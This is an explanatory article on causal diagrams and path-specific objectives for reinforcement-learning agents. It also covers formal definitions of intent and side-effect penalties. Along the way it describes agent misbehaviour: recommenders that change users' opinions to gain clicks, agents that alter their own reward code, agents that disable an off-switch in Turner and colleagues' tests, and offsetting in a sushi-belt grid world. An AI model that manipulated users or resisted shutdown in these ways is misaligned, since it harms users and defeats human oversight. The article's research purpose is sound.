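# Causal diagrams as constraints on a reinforcement-learning agent's reward

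## What does it mean to reward only some of an agent's effects?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. The reward normally depends on what happens, not on how the agent brought it about. A recommender system that receives a point per click gets the same point whether it finds a post the user already wanted to read or changes her so that she wants to read that sort of post. A line of research, much of it from DeepMind and the University of Oxford, tries to separate these two cases with a causal diagram, a drawing of what affects what. The designer traces the routes from the agent's actions to its reward, marks some as permitted, and trains the agent on a reward that counts only the effects along those routes.

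### States, actions and return

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a typical definition. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the environment's state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which is a single number. For a recommender, the action is the choice of post, the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the state has to include anything about the user that affects her future clicks, including her opinions.

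A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it observes. The rewards of a whole run add up to the return. (Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes no difference to anything below.) Because chance enters at several points, training aims at the average, or expected, return of the policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T\right]$$

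The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies maximising expected total reward as an instance of maximising expected utility, the textbook rule of rational choice. One policy is better than another if its average total reward is higher, regardless of how the rewards came about.

Suppose that an upsetting post makes a user more emotional, and that emotional users click more predictably. The clicks she makes next week then count towards the return of the policy that upset her, so training strengthens that policy. This happens even if no one intended to upset users, because the return includes every route by which an action raises reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), said, "The state of the world in this case is your brain". *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar,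 Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the general problem as agents that "maximize expected return by any means necessary".

### Causal models

A causal diagram is a graph without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. For the recommender, three variables are enough: the posts, the user's opinion and the clicks. One arrow runs from posts to clicks, since people click on some posts more than others. A second runs from posts to opinion and a third from opinion to clicks. So there are two routes from posts to clicks, one direct and one by way of the user's mind. (Feedback over time, where today's clicks shape tomorrow's opinion, needs no cycle: each variable gets a separate node for each time step.)

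The arrows alone carry no numbers. A structural causal model adds, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the recommender to explain this. With $D$ for the posts, $O$ for opinion and $U$ for clicks, the model is

$$O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U)$$

where the two $\varepsilon$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the user's mood or the time of day.

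An intervention, written $do(O = o)$, sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, this means replacing $f_O$ with the constant $o$, which removes the arrow from posts into opinion and leaves $f_U$ unchanged. Intervening on a variable can give such different results from observing it that the better decision is reversed. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe a clinic where doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. If everybody got A, 40 per cent would recover. If everybody got B, 20 per cent would, taking 0.2 for the one number that the example leaves open. Yet in the clinic's records, none of the patients on A recover and a quarter of those on B do, because A went only to people too old to recover on either. An agent that learned from these records would pick B, the worse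 treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining is the layer of counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken had another variable been different, with all random noise unchanged. Suppose the noise is a random number between 0 and 1 that each user draws for each post, and she clicks if the number is below her probability of clicking. One user has become so fond of pandas that she clicks on every panda post, so she clicks when she draws 0.7. With her old opinion, she would have had a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a panda post, so she would not have clicked on this one, because 0.7 is above 0.4.

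Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, we can ask how many clicks a user would give to one set of posts if she held the opinion that a different set would have produced. No real user is ever in that position, but we can calculate the answer from the model by computing the opinion from the second set of posts, then putting that opinion and the first set into $f_U$.

A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and some are the quantities it is trained to maximise. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw decisions as squares and the maximised quantities as diamonds, with dotted arrows into each square from whatever the agent can observe when it decides. A decision has no function until someone supplies a policy, which turns the model into an ordinary structural causal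 model. In the recommender's diagram, posts are the square and clicks are the diamond. Opinion is on a path from posts to clicks, so the agent may have an "instrumental control incentive" over it, meaning roughly that changing opinion is one of its means of getting clicks.

### Cats and pandas

A small numerical example shows what difference the second route makes. Suppose the recommender picks five posts in advance, either all cats or all pandas, and shows them one after another. The user clicks to go on to each post and leaves at the first one she refuses, so she can click at most five times.

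She clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 every time. To make the third click she must already have made the first two, so its probability is $0.5^3$, and the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.969$$

She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, which is lower than for the first cat post. But if she clicks, the post changes her opinion of pandas, and she clicks on every panda post after that. She therefore has a 40 per cent chance of clicking five times and a 60 per cent chance of never clicking, an average of 2.0 clicks. An agent trained to maximise expected return shows pandas. It loses more users at the first post than it would with cats, but the extra clicks from users whose opinion changed more than make up for that loss.

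Now repeat the calculation for pandas with her opinion at its original value throughout. Each panda post has a 0.4 chance, the later ones included:

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.660$$

The figure for cats stays where it was, since cat posts did not work by changing her mind.

| Line-up | Expected clicks, opinion free to change | Expected clicks, opinion at its original value |
|---|---|---|
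| Five cat posts | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Five panda posts | 2.000 | 0.660 |

An agent that maximises the right-hand column shows cats. The proposal is to reward the recommender only for the clicks its posts would have drawn if it had not changed the user.

The table also shows that switching from cats to pandas raises expected clicks by 1.031 in total, and that this gain comes entirely from the change in opinion. The route through opinion adds 1.340 clicks, while the direct route subtracts 0.309.

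The company gets 0.969 clicks per user here when it could have had 2.0, and a company that cares only about clicks has no reason to accept that. Excluding the route through opinion excludes good changes of mind as well as bad ones. The numbers would be the same if the user were grateful for her new interest in pandas, or if the posts had drawn her into something that would have appalled her beforehand.

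The example also stipulates a number that ordinary click logs would not provide, the 0.4 probability that a user with her original opinion clicks on a second panda post. In the story, no such user ever sees a second panda post, because anyone who clicked on the first has changed her opinion. For a recommender of this kind, Carey and colleagues suggested rewarding predicted clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The model would be learned from data in which each user sees only one post. Such data would yield the 0.5 and the 0.4 that the right-hand column needs, but it would be much scarcer than ordinary click logs.

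### What the designer has to supply

Farquhar and colleagues generalized the idea into the path-specific objective, a training objective that credits an action only with the part of its effect on reward that travels along chosen paths in the causal diagram. Defining such an objective requires three things beyond the environment and the ordinary reward.

The method depends first on the diagram. If the designer includes posts and clicks but leaves out opinion, the direct route from posts to clicks and the route through opinion merge into a single arrow. The designer then can't exclude the route through opinion, and the agent goes back to showing posts about pandas.

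The designer next chooses which routes to reward. In the example, the designer keeps the arrow from posts to clicks and cuts the one from posts to opinion. Click data can't settle whether this is the right cut, because it is a judgement about which kinds of influence a recommender should be rewarded for. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their main example is people's preferences. They point out that other parts of the same problem can be fairly easy to write a reward for (a company may know exactly what it wants to charge for the bandwidth its videos use), and the ordinary reward can still cover those.

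The remaining item is the designer's choice of default action, which can reverse the agent's behaviour. Even when the agent gets no credit for its effect on the user's opinion, the calculation needs some value for that opinion. The recipe uses the opinion she would have had under the default action. The calculation above implicitly used "show cats" as the default, which leaves her view of pandas unchanged. If the default is "show pandas" instead, the calculation uses the opinion that panda posts would have produced. The panda line-up then scores its full 2.0 again while cats still score 0.969, so the agent shows pandas, even though the diagram and the permitted routes haven't changed.

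The posts an agent shows can still affect a user's opinion, because the designer changes only the copy of the causal diagram used to compute reward. A user who sees five cat posts may well come away with new views about cats, but the agent gets no reward for that change.

### Where the idea came from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in decision analysis to help people make hard choices. Howard had already worked out in the 1960s how to put a value on learning a fact before deciding. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues instead uses the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do, given what its training rewards. The interventions and counterfactuals come from the structural models of Judea Pearl, who in 2001 defined the effect of one variable on another along a chosen set of arrows. Research on algorithmic fairness has also used that definition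 to ask whether someone's race affects a decision about them, and by which route, since some people regard an effect that passes through home address as acceptable and others do not.

An early version of the proposal appeared on a web forum, in Olah and Taylor's *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). They considered an agent whose reward comes from a program the agent can rewrite. They wanted it to maximise its reward while ignoring any effect that runs through the program's source code, so that it would have no incentive to change the code. Their formula has the same structure as the panda calculation, except that the excluded variable takes its value from the agent's own policy instead of from an outside default. A policy counts as optimal if no other policy scores higher when the excluded variable is held at the value the first policy produces. With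 the two line-ups above, all-cats passes this test, but so does all-pandas, because a recommender that already shows pandas has users whose opinions have already changed. A fixed default action removes that ambiguity, but somebody has to choose it.

Other researchers meanwhile developed similar constructions for particular problems. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong proposed a question-answering system that earns its reward in a hypothetical world where no one reads its answer, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues put this and about a dozen other designs into one graphical notation, and Carey and colleagues added the recommender a year later. In 2022 Farquhar and colleagues showed that several of these fixes, including some for agents that interfere with their own reward, were the same operation on different diagrams.

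## How does a causal diagram separate intended effects from side effects?

An action usually has many effects, and only some of them help the agent earn reward. Training a recommender on clicks can favour changing a user's opinions, but it neither encourages nor discourages adding to her electricity bill, because the bill doesn't affect her clicks. A designer who wants to cut the right causal paths needs a way to tell these effects apart. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which agree on easy cases like this one but disagree about effects that the agent foresees and would rather avoid.

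### The instrumental control incentive

Carey and colleagues wanted a definition limited to what the agent can change with the decision it actually has. They found that including every variable the agent would benefit from controlling, if it could, is too broad. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even in a position where it can't bring one about.

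In a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the result by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's expected reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

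In symbols, let $U$ be the total reward, $\mathbf{pa}$ what the agent observes before it decides, and $X_d$ the value X would have had under decision $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when X alone takes that value and everything else follows from the agent's actual policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $\mathbf{pa}$ that can occur and some alternative decision $d$ such that

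$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \mathbf{pa}\right]$$

(The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues prints the inequality without saying whether it must hold for one $d$ or for all of them. The earlier text by Carey and colleagues makes clear that one is enough.)

In one example, a lecturer who cares about her students' test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose that putting it online would reduce attendance and that keeping it offline is her best choice. Attendance carries an instrumental control incentive if the expected results would change when the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell to what it would be if the lecture were online. Illness among the students also affects the results, but it carries no such incentive because she can't influence it. The reviews of her latest research paper, which she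 has read by the time she decides, carry none either because they don't affect the results.

### What the diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$. If no path leads from X to the reward, replacing X with $X_d$ does not change the reward. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal, whatever functions and probabilities the model contains, so the diagram excludes the incentive.

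The presence of a path guarantees only that some model with that diagram has the incentive. Carey (2024) constructs one in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the reward drops to 0.

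A real recommender may not work like this. Its posts might shift users' opinions only on matters that don't affect their clicks, or the clicks it gains from some users might cancel out those it loses from others. According to Carey, nobody has yet established how often a path comes with an actual incentive. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an effect is, so a recommender that gets half its clicks from changed opinions has the same diagram as one that gets one click in a million that way.

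A missing path gives a designer a useful guarantee. If she redefines the reward so that no path runs from posts through the user's real opinions to the reward, she removes the agent's incentive to change those opinions, no matter how posts affect them.

### Intending an outcome

Philosophers and lawyers have long asked a similar question about what people intend to bring about. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway.

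In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it kills one man. If the five had been safe anyway, she would have had no reason to pull the lever, so she intended to save them. She did not intend the man's death, because she would still have pulled the lever if his fate had not depended on it.

To put this formally, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y_\pi$ the values that a set of variables $Y$ takes under $\pi$. The agent intends to affect the variables in $Y$ if

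$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

and no smaller set passes the same test. In words, the alternative becomes at least as good once $Y$ is sure to turn out as it would under $\pi$. Requiring the smallest set keeps out passengers, such as the man's death, that one could otherwise add to the list for free. The reason for testing sets at all is that people often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and any one of these alone would not be worth the money. She intends all three, but not the newsletter the charity then sends her.

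Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way.

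Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on how finely the model divides events into variables. In a variant of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one, and the five people survive only because the trolley hits a man and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the bystander intended the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, she intended the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest using the single variable for someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision. Anyone who draws a diagram for a recommender similarly has to decide whether "the user watches for longer" and "the user is hooked" are one variable or two.

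*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the test. In its example of a side effect, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

Another of their examples, taken from Hal Ashton of University College London, shows why intent has to be judged by outcomes as well as variables. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who has no chance of surviving without surgery and a low chance with it, and the patient dies. The robot intended to affect whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death. It would have a reason not to operate if the patient were guaranteed to live without surgery, but not if the patient were guaranteed to die without it. So if the patient had survived, the robot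 would have intended that outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) handled a nearly identical case, a dangerous lung operation, by requiring the intended outcome to be the best of those the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this fails for a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Suppose this is the most rewarding outcome, although the recommender can't cause it. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends her to "watch" only when she is asleep, and not when she is awake and watching because of the video it chose. Ward and colleagues instead require the outcome to be guaranteed only under particular settings of the random noise, and the set of those settings must also be as small as possible. This excludes the nights when she falls asleep regardless of what the recommender does.

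They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome of X only if a path runs from its decision through X to its reward, which is also the criterion for the control incentive.

### Near-certain by-products

If Bob did not intend to destroy the car, a defendant can deny intending almost anything he did while pursuing another goal. Courts have had to deal with this problem, and lawyers use the term oblique intent for cases where a defendant did not want a result but knew it was virtually certain. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if it explodes. Under the standard direction in a murder case, jurors may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty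 and that the defendant knew it.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) defines oblique intent formally, using a confidence level C between 0 and 1. An agent that directly intends one outcome obliquely intends another if the other's probability is above C given either the action or the intended outcome. The second condition covers a bomber whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the plan works.

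This definition of oblique intent does not refer to what the agent wants, so one can apply it without knowing the agent's reward. It also covers some trivial outcomes. For example, a bomber who would otherwise have gone shopping obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton concedes is slightly strange. A surgeon who has to injure a patient to save him may also obliquely intend the injury, so the law needs separate doctrines to excuse her.

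### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis introduces a concept that does for incentives roughly what oblique intent does for intention. Choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves W, on average, further than $c$ from where the baseline would have left it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c$$

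An agent can cause a side effect even if it gets no reward for it. For example, if users liked persuasive videos before the videos had persuaded them of anything, a recommender would show them those videos and change their opinions, even if it got no reward for changing them.

The two versions of W share the same random noise, so the comparison is between two outcomes for the same user. Carey shows this with a twin graph, which draws the causal model twice with shared background variables. One half contains the posts the recommender shows and the user's resulting opinions. The other half contains inert posts, which don't change opinions, and the opinions she would have had after seeing them. Her original opinions have arrows into both halves. The impact is the distance between her later opinions in the two halves.

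A diagram allows an impact incentive on W if and only if W and the reward are both downstream of the decision. The reward must be downstream because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal. W and the reward can be on different branches. In Bob's case, one branch runs from the fire to the insurance money and another from the fire to Alice's car, so the diagram allows an impact incentive on the car but not a control incentive. The definition of an impact incentive in the thesis contains a misprint, as the theorem that follows it shows. The definition restricts W to variables the decision can't affect, which would make impact incentives impossible.

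### The aircraft bomb under each definition

Ashton assigns values to the outcomes in the aircraft case. The owner of the plane can place a bomb or go shopping. The insurance payment is worth 100 to him, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths of those on board have some negative value, which Ashton leaves open. If that value is −10, and the bomb is sure to explode, the insurer to pay and everyone on board to die, then placing the bomb is worth 90. This is more than the value of shopping, so he places the bomb.

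He intends the payment, because if it were coming anyway, shopping would be worth 101 and he would choose it over the bomb. He also intends the explosion, because if the plane were going to explode anyway, with the payment and the deaths following as usual, shopping would be worth 91 and he would again choose it. He does not intend the deaths, because if they alone were going to happen anyway, shopping would be worth −9 and he would still choose the bomb.

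But the deaths do carry an instrumental control incentive. If the bomber places the bomb but the number of deaths is set to what it would have been had he gone shopping, which is zero, his total rises from 90 to 100. This meets the definition, which requires only that the two totals differ.

The table gives the results for other attitudes to the deaths as well, with shopping as the baseline for impact.

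| Effect | Control incentive | Directly intended | Obliquely intended | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance payment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explosion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deaths, if they cost him 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths, if he is indifferent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths, if he gains 10 from them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deaths, if they cost him 200 | Yes | He intends that nobody dies | No | No |

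Control incentives and direct intention agree when the bomber is indifferent to the deaths, as in most textbook examples of side effects, because the diagram then has no arrow from the deaths to his utility. If he minds the deaths even a little, the arrow appears, and the path criterion no longer separates them from the explosion. The notion of subtractive intent in Carey's thesis shows how the two concepts differ. An agent has subtractive intent to influence a variable if its policy would do no better than the alternative once it lost that influence. The bomber has this intent toward the payment, because without it the bomb is worth −10, which is less than shopping. He does not have it toward the deaths, because without them the bomb is worth 100. He still has a control incentive on the deaths, because a control incentive exists if losing the influence makes any difference, even an improvement.

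The last row of the table shows a risk of cutting routes. When the deaths count as −200 for the owner, the bomb is worth −100, so he goes shopping instead. The deaths still carry a control incentive, and only that incentive keeps the passengers alive. If a designer removed it by leaving the route through the deaths out of the reward, the bomb would be worth 100 again. So a control incentive on something precious does not prove that the agent will harm it. Carey notes that penalising an agent for changing a variable creates a control incentive on that variable, since the agent now has a reason to keep it near its baseline. The diagram does not show in which direction the incentive pushes, so the designer has to find that out separately.

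### Where the agent begins and ends

Whether an effect is a means or a side effect can also depend on which part of a system we call the agent. Carey's example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is Q-learning. In this method, a program learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on a path from its action to its reward, so there may be a control incentive on it. If we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, and say that it maximises the estimate, the next state becomes a side effect. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on the path from the action to the estimate.

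Nothing physical has changed, and the program's influence on the next state may be just as closely tuned to its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another learns to score them. The choosing component behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although under the criterion it has no incentive to do so. They attribute this to the scoring component adapting as well, and conclude that the criterion for a single decision is safe only when nothing else in the system adapts to the imagined change.

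Sequences of decisions cause a milder difficulty, because an incentive at one step can depend on an earlier decision. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. If the first digit entered is 9, the agent has a control incentive on the second digit. If the first is 8, the lock will stay shut whatever comes next, so the agent has no such incentive. Treating the whole policy as a single decision avoids the problem, but the analysis then no longer shows which step the incentive belongs to.

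### Intentions without a model of the world

A person's intentions depend on what he believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the man he ran over, because he did not know who it was. Applying the formal definitions likewise requires the causal model that the agent itself uses, which is hard to determine for a trained neural network.

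Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and normally finds a coin at the end of the level. An agent trained only on normal levels kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

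The test is less reliable with language models. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing the outcome had changed the behaviour, so the test, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive in English, and GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until then. Or it may have made the connection from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

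Agents trained with "model-free" methods such as Q-learning have no model of the world. They learn by trial and error which action to take in each state, and once trained they look up the answer. Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such agents can still have intentions. They note that people do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. They then apply the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition: someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if he wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. On their account, the reward function supplies the desire, and training supplies a substitute for the belief, since it made the action more likely because the action tended to produce the outcome.

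Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. As a fallback, they suggest another of Duff's tests, which is whether the agent would count its action as a failure if the outcome did not occur. Many model-free agents store an estimate of future reward, and a result well below that estimate could stand in for disappointment.

The argument is conceptual and not backed by experiments. Ashton and Franklin also qualify it heavily, concluding that one may only be able to call a model-free agent intentional together with the environment that trained it. The lookup table alone does not show which consequences of an action led to reward, so someone has to supply an outside causal model to separate the means from the side effects. An auditor who has the finished policy but not its training environment may be unable to tell whether a recommender changes its users' preferences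 in order to keep them watching. The behavioural test has the same limitation, because a finished lookup table will respond to a guaranteed outcome only if the agent's observations reflect the guarantee. Otherwise, one would have to retrain the agent with the outcome guaranteed.

The instrumental control incentive concerns the policies that are optimal in a given environment, so it is the same whether the agent finds such a policy by planning or by trial and error.

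## Why not write a better reward function or penalise side effects?

Suppose a designer finds that her recommender has an incentive to change its users' opinions. She can respond in three ways, each of which suits some problems and fails on others. She can put a value on opinions in the reward, so that the recommender gains from good ones and loses from bad ones. She can penalise it for changing opinions at all. Or she can use a path-specific objective, which puts no value on opinions but stops crediting the recommender for clicks it gains by changing them.

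### Leaving a variable out of the formula

An agent can have an incentive to change people's opinions even if its reward formula doesn't include them. In the panda example, the reward was the number of clicks, and the recommender still gained 1.340 clicks per user by making people fond of pandas. The incentive depends on the paths in the diagram, and a variable can lie on a path to the reward without appearing in the formula.

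Farquhar and colleagues show this with a Markov decision process whose state has two parts, a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. Both parts, together with the agent's action, can affect both parts at the next step. Suppose the designer makes the reward depend only on $S$. The diagram still contains the path

$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

so an action can raise the reward two steps later by way of the delicate part. Leaving $Z$ out of the formula removes the incentive only if $Z$ has no effect on $S$ either.

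Training the agent to care only about its next reward does not reliably help. On the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people read a post before deciding whether to "like" it, so the agent can earn its reward from even a single recommendation by changing the reader's mood.

### Delicate state

Delicate state, as described earlier, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues call these two properties subtlety and manipulability, and both matter. In their toy example, an agent pushes someone into a river to reach an ice cream sooner. That person is easy to harm, but the harm is also easy to price, and they concede that an ordinary penalty for pushing would work. (Whether it is safe merely to remove the incentive depends on a third property, stability, which a later section covers.)

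They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

- There may be no agreed ordering of the outcomes, or it may be unethical to write one down. A user's political views are an example.
- The ordering may exist but be too vague for designers to describe reliably. Most people would agree that some users are better informed than others, but few could turn that into a formula.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the computer that calculates the reward, an agent that alters it may also delete the penalty for altering it.
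- The reward may be illegal. A trading firm could easily write a reward for pushing up the price of a share it owns, but acting on it might be market manipulation.
- The designer may have divided up roles on purpose. We may ask a judge to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, even if we care about those consequences ourselves.

Better methods for specifying rewards mainly help with vagueness. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on the dangers of fixing a reward before the agent has learned about its environment, suggests having the agent learn people's preferences over time. But this doesn't determine which political views to reward, and the agent still has a reason to influence whoever supplies the feedback. Ward and colleagues make the same point about giving human raters an AI assistant that warns them of errors and manipulation.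 The assistant makes the rater harder to deceive, but the path from the agent's behaviour through the rater's preferences to the reward remains.

The share price example also shows why one might prefer a path constraint to a penalty. Any large trade moves the price a little, so a penalty on price changes would discourage ordinary trading. A path constraint would remove only the profit from moving the price.

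### Formulas for penalising change

With physical objects, the trouble is usually the number of things to list. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break the vase, scratch the floor or let the cat out, and no designer will think of everything. Side-effect penalties try to cover the whole list with one formula. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

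$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state that the method compares with the actual state, $d$ measures the deviation between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The weight allows some damage when the task requires it, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, but it should be high enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

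One simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken an egg receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability instead measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state. Let $\rho(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}]$, where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. This is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation $d$ is then the average loss over all $n$ possible states, $z_1$ to $z_n$:

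$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \rho(s'_t; z_i) - \rho(s_t; z_i)\big)$$

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could expect to earn from auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then receives

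$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\lambda$ again sets the weight. The auxiliary rewards need not have anything to do with what the designer wants. In small grid-based games, five random ones were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, apparently because breaking things reduces an agent's ability to do many unrelated jobs.

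Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this to deter the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch increases what it can do, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In their tests, agents with a losses-only penalty did disable the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted in the 2018 paper that penalising all changes can also hinder improvements people want.

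The future-task method comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It starts from a reason for minding side effects at all, which is that we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do so:

$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\right]$$

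$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to complete it from state $s$. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. Because of the maximum, the agent earns a full bonus if it could do each task at least as quickly as from the baseline state, and gains nothing by being faster. In a deterministic environment, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

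### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in 2018 in a miniature sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. Once he eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so with relative reachability and this baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt before he can eat it. The researchers call this interference.

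A second option is to compare against the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after saving it, the agent is penalised at every step while the vase stays whole. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks and the penalties end, which is called offsetting.

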